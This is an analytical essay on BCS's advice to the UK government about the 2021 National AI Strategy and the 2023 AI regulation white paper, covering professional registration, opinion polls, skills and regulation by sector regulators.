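# How BCS responded to the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and 2023 AI regulation white paper

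## BCS, the two government documents and what BCS submitted

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the United Kingdom's professional body for computing. It began as the British Computer Society, and government papers still use that name. Between 2021 and 2023, BCS advised the UK government on two documents about artificial intelligence (AI). The National AI Strategy of September 2021 is a ten-year plan for research, skills, investment and governance. The white paper of March 2023, a formal policy statement that ministers put before Parliament, set out how the government meant to regulate AI and came with a public consultation. BCS backed the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, with reservations, and argued throughout that people who build AI should meet professional standards and be accountable for their work.

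### What BCS is and what it stands to gain

BCS is a charity. Its Royal Charter, a grant from the Crown that sets an organisation's purpose, commits it to advancing the education and practice of computing for the public's benefit. In June 2023 it had just under 70,000 members and more than fifty specialist groups, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023), its published record of a meeting it hosted that month. It also accredits computing degrees at more than ninety universities and offers qualifications for IT professionals and ordinary users, as it explained in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022).

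BCS also keeps professional registers. Professional registration means joining such a register, which requires people to prove their competence and accept a code of conduct. Chartered status is a senior title that a professional body awards under its Royal Charter. Both are voluntary in computing, so anyone may build and sell software without them, whereas a doctor needs a licence to practise.

This gives BCS a commercial interest in part of its advice, because any move towards professional registration would bring it members, fees and standing. In its 2022 response to the government, BCS described an imaginary logistics company that fails an AI compliance check and recovers partly by helping its HR and IT staff to register with professional bodies. After the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, BCS asked for a requirement that AI practitioners register,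 ideally as Chartered professionals.

BCS's word alone should carry little weight on registration and qualifications, because it has an interest in both and some of the figures it used to support them come from opinion polls it commissioned. Its advice on them could still be right. A professional body can be expected to believe in professionalism, and as a charity BCS has no shareholders. Its other advice is easier to trust. BCS gained nothing obvious by asking how Ofcom, the communications regulator, would cope with extra work, or by urging the government to stay close to European Union rules.

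### The strategy and the white paper

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. The strategy makes three assumptions about the coming decade: that progress in AI depends on people, data, computing power and finance, all of which countries compete for; that AI will become mainstream in much of the economy; and that regulation will have to keep pace. It has a matching "pillar" for each assumption: investing in the long-term needs of AI research and business, spreading the benefits of AI to every sector and region, and governing AI effectively.

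Under these pillars the UK government listed actions with deadlines. Within three months it would publish a roadmap for AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show that they do what their makers claim and meet stated requirements. Within six months it would research the skills that employees need to use AI, pilot an AI Standards Hub and publish a white paper on regulation. Much of the evidence behind the strategy came through the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019. The council's own roadmap of January 2021, which made 16 recommendations, had called for a national strategy.

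The white paper took eighteen months instead of six. On 18 July 2022 the government issued a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, whose title BCS reused for its response. In it the government proposed a set of principles for existing regulators to apply, with only a little coordination between them. Many respondents wanted stronger central coordination, and the government changed its design accordingly.

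The full proposals, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), followed on 29 March 2023. Their starting point was regulating use: setting rules for what people do with an AI system and the harm it may cause there, and not for the technology itself. Ministers gave the example of a chatbot, which poses one kind of risk when it summarises a long article and quite another when it gives medical advice. Five cross-sectoral principles, meant for every regulator, set the common ground:

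- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably and securely, and organisations should keep checking and managing the risks.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
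- **Accountability and governance.** Identifiable people or organisations should answer for a system throughout its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** Those whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

The government gave sector regulators the job of applying these principles. These are existing bodies that each cover one field or type of issue, such as Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office, which protects personal data. The government ruled out a new AI regulator and kept several central functions for itself: monitoring how well the framework worked, assessing risks across the economy, scanning for new developments, supporting trials of new products, educating businesses and the public, and keeping UK rules compatible with those abroad.

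At first the principles would have no statutory force. The UK government feared that rigid legal duties would hold back innovation and quickly become outdated. It expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but said it might not do so if monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. A consultation of 33 questions ran until 21 June 2023.

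### What BCS published, and whose views it carried

BCS's first paper, *Priorities for the National AI Strategy* (2021), offered advice before the strategy came out. BCS published it in August 2021 as a "policy discussion document". Bill Mitchell, then BCS's director of policy, wrote it, partly from views BCS had gathered through its boards, according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly's *BCS: more diverse workforce key to UK AI ethics global leadership*. The department responsible for digital policy and its Office for AI already knew the contents. Mitchell asked the government to aim for four outcomes: public trust in AI, a more diverse AI workforce, qualifications that help people out of the digital divide, and faster progress on cutting carbon emissions.

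The paper's effect is hard to judge. BCS acknowledged that the AI Council's roadmap and an earlier National Data Strategy already covered its four outcomes to some degree, but argued that the outcomes deserved "top billing". Where the published strategy matches BCS's requests, the idea may equally have come from the AI Council, which had a more direct route to ministers.

The September 2022 response is BCS's most detailed reply to the government on regulation. The eight-page document names no individual author and gives BCS's institutional view. BCS welcomed the July policy paper "with caveats" and set out nine matters that needed more thought, from extra principles to overlaps between regulators. A companion BCS news item, *Light touch approach to AI regulation welcomed by IT industry body*, added comments from the chairs of BCS's software testing and information security groups. Because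 BCS was answering the policy paper, some of its criticisms concern a draft that the government later revised. For instance, BCS wrote before ministers proposed the central functions.

BCS first responded to the white paper through its chief executive, Rashik Parmar. In BCS's *Pro-innovation approach to AI regulation white paper welcomed by professional body*, he said the proposals struck "the right regulatory balance" and praised the decision to regulate how AI is used. The government quoted him in its own announcement, alongside Microsoft, DeepMind, Rolls-Royce and the trade association techUK. His comments show that BCS supported the plan in outline. They included no detailed criticism, which would have been out of place in a launch-day quotation.

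BCS also claimed some credit for the white paper's contents. In a spring 2023 news round-up, BCS (2023) reported that its senior members and staff had worked closely with the new science and technology department on the paper and had "successfully argued for additions", including AI sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which firms try out a product with a regulator before or during its release. In her foreword to the white paper, however, the minister, Michelle Donelan, attributed the sandbox recommendation to Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had reviewed regulation and innovation. BCS's written response of September 2022 does not mention sandboxes. BCS may well have argued for them in meetings, and Vallance and BCS may both have wanted them, but only BCS's own account supports its claim.

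BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing pause* followed in May 2023. The Fellows Technical Advisory Group (F-TAG), a panel of more than twenty senior BCS members, wrote it with help from BCS's specialist groups. Its editors were Adam Leon Smith, who chaired F-TAG and was chief technology officer of the company Dragonfly, and Sam De Silva, a partner in an international law firm and chair of BCS's law group. BCS put its own name to the argument and later called the document its "flagship paper", so it counts as BCS policy. It mainly argued against an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which had called in March for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. F-TAG discussed the government's white paper as part of its case that governance could manage the risks without a pause.

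In June 2023 BCS hosted two roundtables for the Office for AI, and the records of these meetings have a different status. Fourteen people took part in the first, on how AI regulation could help marginalised groups. Some held posts in BCS groups, while others came from organisations such as OpenUK, the Open Data Institute and IBM. BCS ran the second, on safety and risk, with the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), a partnership of 43 engineering bodies, including BCS, led by the Royal Academy of Engineering. BCS's *AI Regulation*, the record of that meeting, lists 17 people. Most were academics and engineers, and two were officials from the Office for AI.

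Views that participants expressed at these meetings are not BCS policy unless BCS also stated them elsewhere, but the summaries can blur the difference. For example, the second record opens with the point that certifying engineers and developers will build public trust. In the discussion below it, BCS attributes that view to one speaker, Carolyn Ten Holter of the University of Oxford, and reports a warning from another, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, that a certificate does not guarantee competence.

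Smith was involved in nearly all of this work. He commented on the 2022 response as chair of the software testing group, edited the F-TAG paper and spoke at both roundtables. Policy Connect's *AI and Ethics* records that he had also given opening remarks at a parliamentary group's meeting on the white paper in April 2023. When the same point on standards or testing appears in several BCS documents, it may be one expert's view repeated, so the repetition adds little evidence.

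### The missing replies

BCS's dated public list of its policy papers contains no reply to the published National AI Strategy (BCS, 2026). The entries for September 2021 concern digital regulation, digital identity and adult skills funding. No BCS comment on the strategy from that month has turned up elsewhere, though a short press quotation could easily have been missed.

The list also has no question-by-question reply to the white paper. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the F-TAG paper, and BCS had certainly planned to reply. On launch day BCS announced that it would work with its members on a response by the June deadline, and in its spring round-up it described that work as under way. By the summer, BCS (2023) instead presented the two roundtables "as part of a response" to the white paper.

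The government's records do not show whether BCS responded to the consultation. The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), the official consultation page, gives a total of 409 written responses. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the reply ministers published in February 2024, lists 207 respondents who used the online survey. The list includes the Operational Research Society, one of BCS's partners in an alliance on data science standards, but not BCS. BCS therefore did not use the online survey, but it may have replied by email. The government analysed 150 emailed submissions without naming who sent them, and the NEPC, which undoubtedly responded, is also missing from the list.

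The clearest written evidence that the roundtables fed into the consultation is the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) submission, *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*. In it, the NEPC answered the government's questions one by one and drew on both roundtables, dating the one on safety to 5 June. The NEPC also used its own earlier work on autonomous systems and comments from Academy Fellows, so its answers cannot be taken as BCS's opinions. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Responsible AI* page also lists the joint roundtables as one of several sources.

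Officials had heard the discussions directly too. The UK government thanked BCS by name for helping to organise roundtables. When it summarised what it had learned from researchers, it mentioned calls to certify AI engineers and developers, in words close to those of BCS's second record. The most likely explanation is that the roundtables took the place of a formal reply. Unless an emailed reply turns up, the main sources for BCS's own view of the white paper are Parmar's statement and the F-TAG paper. The 2022 response adds detail on points that the government carried over from its earlier draft.

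## Professional standards, professional bodies and skills

### The argument from public trust

BCS wanted higher professional standards mainly because it thought the public would not accept AI without them. BCS made this argument most fully in its August 2021 paper, in four steps:

1. AI will bring the benefits ministers want only if the public trusts it. Ministers had already accepted as much in their National Data Strategy.
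2. The public lost trust during the pandemic because people who built and ran computer systems fell short in competence or ethics, and nobody held them to account.
3. Competence, ethical values and accountability are the core of professional practice, so better professional practice would repair trust.
4. The government should therefore work with professional bodies to update the existing standards for software development to cover AI, and then ensure that individuals and organisations adopt them.

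BCS wanted to build on existing standards. The Civil Service already had guidance on automated decisions, checking the code behind data analysis, and buying AI. In health care, a federation of professional bodies had offered voluntary registration to data and IT specialists since 2016. These examples show that organisations can write and use such standards. BCS concluded that wider adoption of these standards was "likely to significantly build public trust", but it gave no evidence that trust had risen in any service that had adopted them.

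It also cited a government survey in which about a thousand businesses ranked professionalism second among the data skills they most wanted to improve. The businesses may have taken the word to mean little more than good conduct at work, since the survey listed data ethics separately.

### Buying AI only from professional suppliers

BCS proposed using the government's buying power to get the standards adopted. Departments would buy AI only from suppliers that could show high standards of competence, ethics and accountability in their own firms and throughout their supply chains. BCS thought this needed no legislation because the government's procurement guidelines already set such standards for civil servants, and ministers would only have to amend them to cover bidders too. BCS expected that firms would improve their practice to win contracts, and that private companies would then demand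 the same standards when they bought AI that affects the public.

The government could plausibly require this of its suppliers, since a large customer can set conditions without a new law. But BCS did not explain what evidence a bidder would submit, who would check it or how a small firm could afford to comply. A department that buys access to an American company's model would have to vouch for that company's engineers without meeting them. BCS predicted that private buyers would follow, but many systems that affect people's lives, such as those that banks and employers use, never go through a government tender.

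BCS later supplied part of the missing detail in *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), which proposed requiring professional registration for public sector technology jobs and for winning digital contracts, starting with the senior staff who lead the work. Buyers can easily check a register, and the requirement would also give suppliers a reason to pay for registration with bodies such as BCS.

### What the opinion polls measured

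BCS drew its evidence on trust from two surveys it commissioned from the polling company YouGov in autumn 2020. The September survey asked 2,076 UK adults which organisations they trusted to use algorithms to make decisions about them personally. Of these, 53% said they trusted none. Health and social care bodies were the most trusted, at 17%, while 10% trusted the government.

YouGov questioned another 2,063 adults between 16 and 19 October, according to Research Live's *Public backs independent regulation for IT industry*. Of these, 63% disagreed that new computer science graduates "are qualified to write software that makes life decisions about people", and 18% agreed. Most (62%) agreed that people who develop software that can significantly affect lives should be "qualified as a government-approved Chartered professional", while 17% disagreed and 21% did not know.

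The surveys cannot show that the events of 2020 had eroded trust or that poor professional practice was often the root cause, though BCS presented them as proof of both. BCS gave no earlier figures for comparison, and none of the four questions it published asked people why they distrusted algorithms.

Other answers weaken the case for a remedy aimed at individual developers. When the October survey asked who should be responsible for the ethical side of digital technology, 59% chose an independent regulating body and only 13% chose the individual programmer. Research Live reported that half of the respondents felt they could trust computer scientists to create AI that would improve their lives. People may have distrusted the organisations that use algorithms more than the people who write them.

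YouGov polled 2,202 adults for BCS on 6 and 7 August 2025. According to BCS, 85% agreed that registration and an independent code of conduct should be compulsory for IT professionals whose systems affect the public, as they are for doctors and lawyers. For AI roles with a high impact on people's lives, 82% wanted chartered or registered staff. Three quarters said registration would make them trust an IT professional more, although only 21% said "a lot more".

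BCS called this support "irrefutable". The majorities are large, but the questions, as BCS reports them, included no costs and no choice between registration and other safeguards. Opinion was more divided on who should uphold standards: 50% named an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator. In a separate poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The public seems to want some kind of independent oversight, and registration is one popular form.

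A proper test of whether registration works would compare errors, complaints or audit results between registered and unregistered teams, or before and after an employer made registration compulsory. BCS offered no such comparison in 2021 or 2025. Polls can't answer the question, because people might trust registered developers more even if their software were no safer, in which case a register would only make the public less careful.

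### What went wrong in 2020

The second step of the argument, that poor professional practice caused the loss of trust, depends on six episodes that BCS listed from May to November 2020. One fits the claim very well. In October, Public Health England lost 16,000 COVID-19 test results because someone made an error when transferring a data file to an Excel spreadsheet. Competent data engineers would have automated such an important task and checked the result.

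The exam results of August 2020 are a harder case. Ministers had cancelled exams, and England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to estimate pupils' GCSE and A-level grades. After a public outcry, the education secretary apologised. BCS concluded that such work needs experts from several disciplines who follow professional standards. But ministers had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of previous years. Teachers' estimates were higher overall, so any method that followed the instruction had to lower many of them. Chartered developers might have warned ministers more forcefully, but they could not have removed the conflict between the policy and what pupils saw as fair. *Public poll calls for ethics regulator for IT industry*, a report on BCS's October poll by the local business news site Business Biscuit, also referred to criticism of IT "and its implementation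 by policy makers".

In another of the episodes, the software worked. Newspapers attacked the code of Professor Neil Ferguson's epidemic model, which had influenced the decision to impose a lockdown. BCS itself says that later checks found the code fit for purpose, but that most of the public saw only the criticism. BCS's partial answer is that scientists had not generally adopted the software standards that make code easy for outsiders to read and rerun, and that clearer code would have been easier to defend.

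The NHS contact-tracing app's problems also had several causes. BCS cited technical difficulties and problems with collecting data ethically, but Apple's and Google's privacy rules also prevented the app from gathering data as officials had intended. The remaining episodes concerned the NHS's long record of IT trouble and faults in the test and trace system. The six cases are better evidence about public sector IT in general than about AI. Poor professional practice contributed to several of them, but so did political decisions, press coverage and other companies' rules, which a register of developers would not change.

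BCS had broadened its proposals by 2024, after the Post Office scandal, in which non-specialists used evidence from the Horizon computer system to prosecute sub-postmasters, with tragic results. It still wanted every technologist in a high-stakes AI role to register. Business Biscuit's *Whistleblowing and professional licenses are key to preventing the 'AI version'* reports that it also wanted large organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI, chief executives to share the accountability, and staff to have safe ways to report wrongdoing. About 19% of the IT professionals BCS surveyed had faced an ethical challenge at work in 2023. The broader proposals make a better case than the one BCS made in 2021, because a code of conduct does little good if a manager can overrule the engineer who objects.

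### Registers, chartered status and licences

Registration, chartered status and a licence to practise have different requirements. According to BCS, applicants to its register of IT technicians must be BCS members, meet its standard and pay £25 a year. Applicants for chartered status need a supporter who knows their work, such as an employer, client or colleague. A volunteer assessor who already holds the title then judges the application, and a panel reviews the assessor's recommendation, according to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)*. BCS's public register lists only members who have chosen to appear. People who fail, leave or never apply can still build software, which a compulsory licence would prevent.

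Press coverage has blurred these differences. When the competition regulator began a review of the AI market in 2023, BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said he would not want a surgeon without competence and a code of ethics to operate on him, yet IT professionals could build complex technologies without the same professionalism. He wanted professionalism that was "certified in the right way". BCS later noted that the media had widely quoted him as saying that IT professionals should have a licence to develop AI. In the words BCS reproduced, he did not call for a licence, but his comparison with surgeons, who do need one, suggests it.

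BCS has since moved closer to calling for AI professionals to be licensed. In 2024 Parmar asked why they should not be "licensed and registered too", as Business Biscuit reported. In a February 2025 BCS paper, its president, Alastair Revell, called for the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas such as AI, with regular renewal, so that removal from the register would amount to being struck off. BCS's formal recommendation in the same paper was only that the government should "support" chartered status in high-stakes roles, but BCS's current policy list uses the word "require". In its *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (April 2026), BCS asked the government to back registration frameworks and did not mention a licence. BCS clearly wants registration to become normal in high-stakes work, including in private companies, but it has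 not settled whether the law, employers or customers should enforce it.

BCS has been clearer about who should register. In 2025 it defined high-impact roles as those that involve automated decisions about access to essential services, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure. Most programmers would not need to register under this definition. It is harder to apply to people who build general-purpose models, since they may not know which customers will later use the models to assess benefit claims.

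The weakness of a voluntary code is that careless people need not sign it. BCS's security specialists saw a similar problem in March 2024, when they told the government that a mandatory cyber security code for company directors might work better than a voluntary one, according to BCS's *Policy consultations and research*. Revell implicitly accepts that voluntary codes have this weakness by wanting a licence.

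BCS's commercial interest also shows in its 2025 recommendation of its own register by name, and in the AI courses it advertises on *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*, the web page where it cites the YouGov results. However, BCS accepts supporters for chartered status who follow another professional body's code, and in 2022 it wrote of registration with "appropriate professional bodies", not only with itself. It can also point to the Government Economic Service, which already benchmarks economists' jobs across the civil service. BCS's strongest reply would be a record of enforcement, with numbers of complaints, findings against members and removals from the register, but its 2021, 2025 and 2026 papers gave no such figures. Even with good enforcement, a certificate would not guarantee competence, a problem Ibrahim Habli raised at the June 2023 roundtable.

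BCS made the comparison with other professions again in September 2026, when its deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI developers with doctors, lawyers and engineers, according to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). She extended the argument to people who test and audit AI, and said that four in five BCS members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. That suggests practitioners would not resist such training, although people who join a professional body are likely to favour professional standards already.

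### An invented company that fails its check

In its September 2022 response, BCS tried to show how professional standards and regulation could support each other. It wanted regulators to give as much freedom to innovate as possible to organisations that could show they were ethical, competent and accountable. It proposed that regulators work with professional bodies on codes of practice, with much of the content applying in every sector. BCS cited the government's proposed voluntary code for app developers and app stores as a precedent.

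BCS illustrated the idea with an imaginary national logistics company. Its HR department uses a new AI system to make decisions about staff performance, and management tells an understaffed, underfunded IT department to make sure the system complies with new AI rules. The IT staff lack expertise in data science and have no influence over the managers who use the system. They answer to the finance director, who does not oversee HR's use of AI and so cannot assure the board that it complies.

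The company fails its compliance check. With help from regulators, it appoints a chief technology officer who reports to the board and takes charge of AI compliance. It also helps its HR and IT teams register with professional bodies. Staff become more satisfied and stay longer, and the regulator approves the system.

The first half of the story shows convincingly how compliance fails when responsibility and authority are held by different people. BCS chose the ending, so the second half is not evidence that registration works. Most of the recovery comes from the new executive and the direct line to the board, and the company might have recovered just as well without registering anyone. The recovery also begins with a check that the company can fail. A real company might never have faced such a check, because the white paper's principles had no statutory force and created no general approval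 process for AI.

BCS said in the same document that when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect, many smaller organisations decided that the simplest way to comply was to keep as little data as possible. A company that failed an AI check might likewise abandon the system and leave its management unchanged. For this reason, BCS wanted regulators to help organisations adapt, but such help would require money and staff time.

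### Routes into AI work

Higher standards would be of little use without enough people to meet them. In 2021 BCS criticised education and training as "linear", with students having to choose a profession by the age of 16 and follow a single path into it. This shut out adults who wanted to move into AI later, especially those without qualifications in science, technology, engineering or maths.

BCS found a gap in the existing training options. The AI apprenticeship was at Level 7, equivalent to a master's degree. T-levels, the technical courses for school leavers, took two years of full-time study and required a three-month placement, which was hard to find in poor areas with few technology employers. The government's Skills Bootcamps, short courses for adults, offered no direct route into data science or AI. BCS wanted modular qualifications of different sizes that people could fit around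 work and caring for a family. It cited the University of Otago in New Zealand, which taught digital health online and accepted applicants without a degree if they had equivalent work experience.

BCS also argued for diversity. Women were under-represented in the UK's IT workforce in 2020, at 20%, and black women made up 0.7% of IT specialists. BCS expected more varied teams to be better at spotting discrimination in the systems they built, and saw flexible routes into the profession as the way to recruit them. It did not measure how much a team's make-up changes the fairness of its software.

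The National AI Strategy, published a month later, matched much of this in outline. The UK government acknowledged that employers could not find AI training that was "business-focused, modular and flexible". Besides its research into employees' skills, it promised AI courses within the Bootcamps and better careers information. It also continued to fund master's conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. More than 1,200 students had enrolled in the first year, of whom over 40% were women and a quarter were black.

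These actions fell short of BCS's request in two ways. First, conversion courses help people who already have a degree, and the government promised to study the gap in modular training but did not promise new qualifications to fill it. Second, the government's table of key actions did not include professional registration or a requirement that suppliers meet professional standards. The overlap between the request and the actions is weak evidence of BCS's influence, because the conversion courses and Bootcamps already existed when BCS wrote its paper.

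BCS returned to the subject in February 2025, after ministers set a target of training tens of thousands of AI professionals by 2030. Besides chartered status, it asked for AI literacy in schools, support for higher apprenticeships, more women in technology and better ways for adults to retrain. Women still held only 20% of IT jobs. BCS said the scarcity of part-time work was an obstacle, as 5% of technology jobs were part-time, compared with 23% in other sectors.

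In that paper, BCS estimated that at least 60% of UK workers lacked the skills to use AI responsibly. It said it had based the figure on the government-commissioned AI Skills for Business Competency Framework, but showed no calculation. The draft framework, Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Skills for Business Framework* (2023), sets out typical worker profiles and what each worker should be able to do, so that employers can identify training needs. To reach 60%, BCS would also have had to estimate how many workers fit each profile and how many of them fell short. Without those estimates, readers cannot check the figure, and the true share could be higher or lower.

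BCS's surveys are better evidence of a shortage, though they record opinions rather than test skills. In its April 2026 submission, BCS reported that 61% of senior technology leaders saw AI as the deepest skills gap in their organisations, up from 59% a year earlier.

The government has since focused mainly on teaching basic skills to large numbers of people. The UK Government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* set out a plan for 7.5 million workers to gain essential AI skills by 2030 through a partnership with companies including Google and Microsoft. By early 2026 the government was speaking of 10 million people, in a statement quoted in the Institute for Social and Economic Research's *Major jump in tech adoption*. Support for higher-level retraining was cut. BCS had urged ministers in December 2024 to keep funding Level 7 apprenticeships, but from January 2026 the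 government stopped paying for new ones in England for most people aged 22 or over. This removed one of the few ways for career changers to earn while training for advanced AI work.

In April 2026 BCS was still asking MPs for modular learning and criticising "linear" training. Its wish for more open routes is in tension with Revell's idea of a licence, since a compulsory qualification would make entry harder for career changers. BCS could reduce the conflict by reserving the licence for senior people who approve high-impact systems and letting newcomers work under their supervision, much as junior doctors do.

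## Regulation by existing sector regulators

### Why BCS backed regulating use

In September 2022 BCS supported extending the remit of existing regulators to cover AI "based on its use and likely impact". It called a light-touch approach sensible because AI technologies were new and changing quickly.

Fast change is a reason for flexible rules, but a new AI regulator could write those too. The case for existing regulators depends on their knowledge of their own fields. A medicines regulator, for example, knows how a missed diagnosis can harm a patient and already has powers over the devices that doctors use. Ministers added in the white paper that a new cross-sector body would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. BCS had doubts about whether sector regulators could learn enough about AI to use what they know, as this approach requires.

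BCS also agreed that regulators should concentrate on clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities, provided they were free to take more care with new applications that nobody had tried in the real world. An untried application has no record of harm, so a regulator that waited for evidence would act only after someone was hurt.

### The 2022 caveats and the government's answers

BCS asked how the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom would manage the extra work. AI systems change often, and Ofcom was also preparing for the Online Safety Bill. Ministers responded in the white paper with the central functions, which took over some monitoring and risk assessment from regulators. In February 2024 the UK government reported that it had recruited a team to assess AI risks across the economy, and it promised regulators £10 million for skills and tools. It also asked 14 regulators to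 publish their plans for AI by 30 April. An equal split would give each of the 14 about £700,000, which might pay for a small specialist team but not for regular checks on products that keep changing.

BCS worried that regulators with overlapping remits might interpret the same principle differently, and gave fairness as an example. With a bank's lending model, the data protection regulator might ask whether the bank uses personal data as customers would expect, while the equality regulator might ask whether the model disadvantages a protected group, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. The government promised guidance, a steering committee of officials and regulators, and a pilot advice service run by four regulators. These should help firms find out what each regulator requires. But ministers described the committee's job as sharing knowledge and coordinating, and mentioned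 no power to settle disagreements between regulators.

BCS wanted the government to treat data quality as a separate issue. An algorithm that passes its tests on clean data may give unacceptable results on real data with missing or inaccurate entries. Other organisations later asked ministers to add data quality to the principles. Ministers replied that the principles already covered data protection, but that is a different issue, since a hospital can lawfully hold records that are wrong.

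The government left exemptions largely unresolved. BCS had asked for transparency and "appropriate checks and balances" if AI rules exempted some bodies, and cited the exceptions for police and intelligence services in the Data Protection Act 2018. Ministers kept the existing exemptions for needs such as defence and national security. For the police, they pointed to a non-statutory covenant on using AI that police chiefs had endorsed.

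BCS asked for new rules to be introduced gradually because it expected schools, NHS trusts, farms, and building and logistics firms to struggle with them. It cited a Royal Society report which found that organisations in every region lacked both technicians and managers who knew how to adopt new technology. The government in effect met this request by starting without legal duties, which gave organisations time but no extra staff. It did less about untried uses of AI. Its central team would look out for new risks, but each regulator would have to rely on its existing powers to act early.

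Little of this appeared in BCS's statement on the white paper in March 2023. The comments it published from Rashik Parmar ran to fewer than 200 words, compared with eight pages the previous September. He praised the plan, including its central function, and did not mention regulators' workload, data quality or exemptions. BCS had not dropped these concerns, and had repeated those about data quality and exemptions to MPs in November 2022. Ministers could therefore present BCS as a supporter while several of its conditions remained unmet.

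### "Problematic" systems and the missing approval stage

BCS used the word "problematic" for an AI system with all five of these features:

- It is automated and must process streams of data in real time.
- It uses probabilistic, self-learning algorithms to inform decisions that have significant consequences for people.
- Its owners use it in a way that makes it hard to discover how it reaches decisions.
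- No fixed procedure can settle a challenge to one of its decisions.
- Its decisions ultimately depend on judgement, which requires an understanding of the wider context.

A system that monitors payments and freezes the accounts of suspected fraudsters could have all five features. But the definition excludes some harmful systems. The exam-grading algorithm of 2020, one of BCS's main examples of lost public trust, did not process live data or learn as it ran, so it would not count as problematic. The features work better as separate warning signs, and BCS also said that they should "trigger alarm bells".

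BCS also claimed that problematic systems would probably fail the government's principles and "would not gain regulatory approval" without significant changes to their design. This assumes that AI systems need approval before use, but the government proposed no general approval stage. In its 2024 response, it recorded that a couple of respondents had suggested additions such as pre-market approvals, and said it was exploring permits and licences for developers of the most capable models. Systems needed approval only where other laws already required it. BCS's F-TAG acknowledged this in May 2023, noting that medical devices and other safety-critical products already had to pass a conformity assessment.

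A problematic system for screening job applicants could therefore go straight into use. A regulator might act later if the system broke data protection or equality law, but by then the system would have rejected applicants. BCS's evidence to the Commons science committee, BCS (2022), was more realistic in saying that the aim should be to prevent such systems from making decisions about people in the first place, through good governance inside organisations. The same evidence gave reason to doubt that organisations would manage this alone. Of more than 4,400 members BCS surveyed in 2018, 24% rated ethical practice where they worked as low or very low, and 32% as high or very high.

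### Fairness and redress for marginalised groups

BCS's June 2023 roundtable on marginalised groups showed how much the white paper had left for regulators to decide. BCS reported that all 14 participants thought AI could improve life for these groups if the government showed leadership and the people affected were properly involved.

On fairness, Jack Painter of WISE, which promotes women in science and engineering, said AI could make recruitment more objective by removing individual bias. He wanted certified professionals with training in diversity to build such systems. Mark Martin, co-founder of UKBlackTech, said AI had previously been "done to" marginalised communities, and warned against making data entirely anonymous. Nobody can check how a system treats a group if the data do not show who belongs to it.

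Adam Leon Smith, F-TAG's chair, said that making a model work well for many different groups would reduce its accuracy for the "so-called average person", and he expected no solution to this for about five years. Some models do have this trade-off, but better data can reduce it. Elsa Zekeng, who founded BCS's Embrace group, described a skin cancer test that failed on black and ethnic minority patients because its developers had used too little data from those patients. Where a trade-off remains, a regulator has to decide how much accuracy one group should lose so that another can gain, and the fairness principle does not settle that.

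Participants said less about redress, although BCS had asked them about it directly. Kavita Kapoor, chair of the Pride in BCS group, wanted people to be able to challenge AI that affected them badly. Anne-Marie Imafidon, chief executive of Stemettes, cited a report in which 52% of retail and logistics workers did not understand why their employers collected their data. These workers are unlikely to contest a decision, because they may not know that a system made it.

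BCS recorded no proposal for a complaints body. However, in its summary of three roundtables on public trust and marginalised communities, the government reported strong support for a central AI ombudsman.

### A statutory duty and regulators' capacity

BCS took no position on the proposed duty to have due regard to the principles, either in Parmar's statement or in the F-TAG paper. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) took a cautious position. It reported the view of one Royal Academy of Engineering Fellow, who had talked to many regulators, especially the Health and Safety Executive, and expected regulators to adopt the principles anyway, so a duty "may not make much difference in practice". The NEPC added that any duty would need guidance for each field, and that a duty could help to strengthen the principles.

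Most respondents to the consultation were keener on a duty and agreed that it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. The two views are compatible, because a willing regulator needs no duty, but one with a tight budget may put its legal obligations ahead of voluntary principles.

The NEPC was more worried about capacity. It said that regulators did not understand AI well enough, could not keep up with new developments and had to compete with industry for a small pool of specialists. It proposed training courses for regulators and more cooperation between them, though nobody had a mandate to organise that cooperation. It considered central functions helpful but "not sufficient", because each regulator would still have to decide which risks to accept and what evidence to demand. These answers came mainly from the NEPC's earlier work on autonomous systems rather than the BCS-led roundtables,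 but they support BCS's 2022 concern about workload.

### The case against relying on existing regulators

Five law academics at the University of Bristol, including Charlesworth and Fotheringham, rejected much of the government's plan in *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'*. They called it an "innovation first" approach that favoured industry over the public. They argued that the principles were too vague to turn into enforceable requirements, and that the small legal change that ministers were considering would not give regulators the means to enforce them.

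The government replied that starting without legislation kept the system adaptable, and that regulators could already enforce existing law. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office had acted against organisations whose AI broke data protection rules, and the medicines regulator could order unsafe devices off the market. This is a good answer where an existing law covers the harm, although it does not help someone treated badly by an opaque but lawful system.

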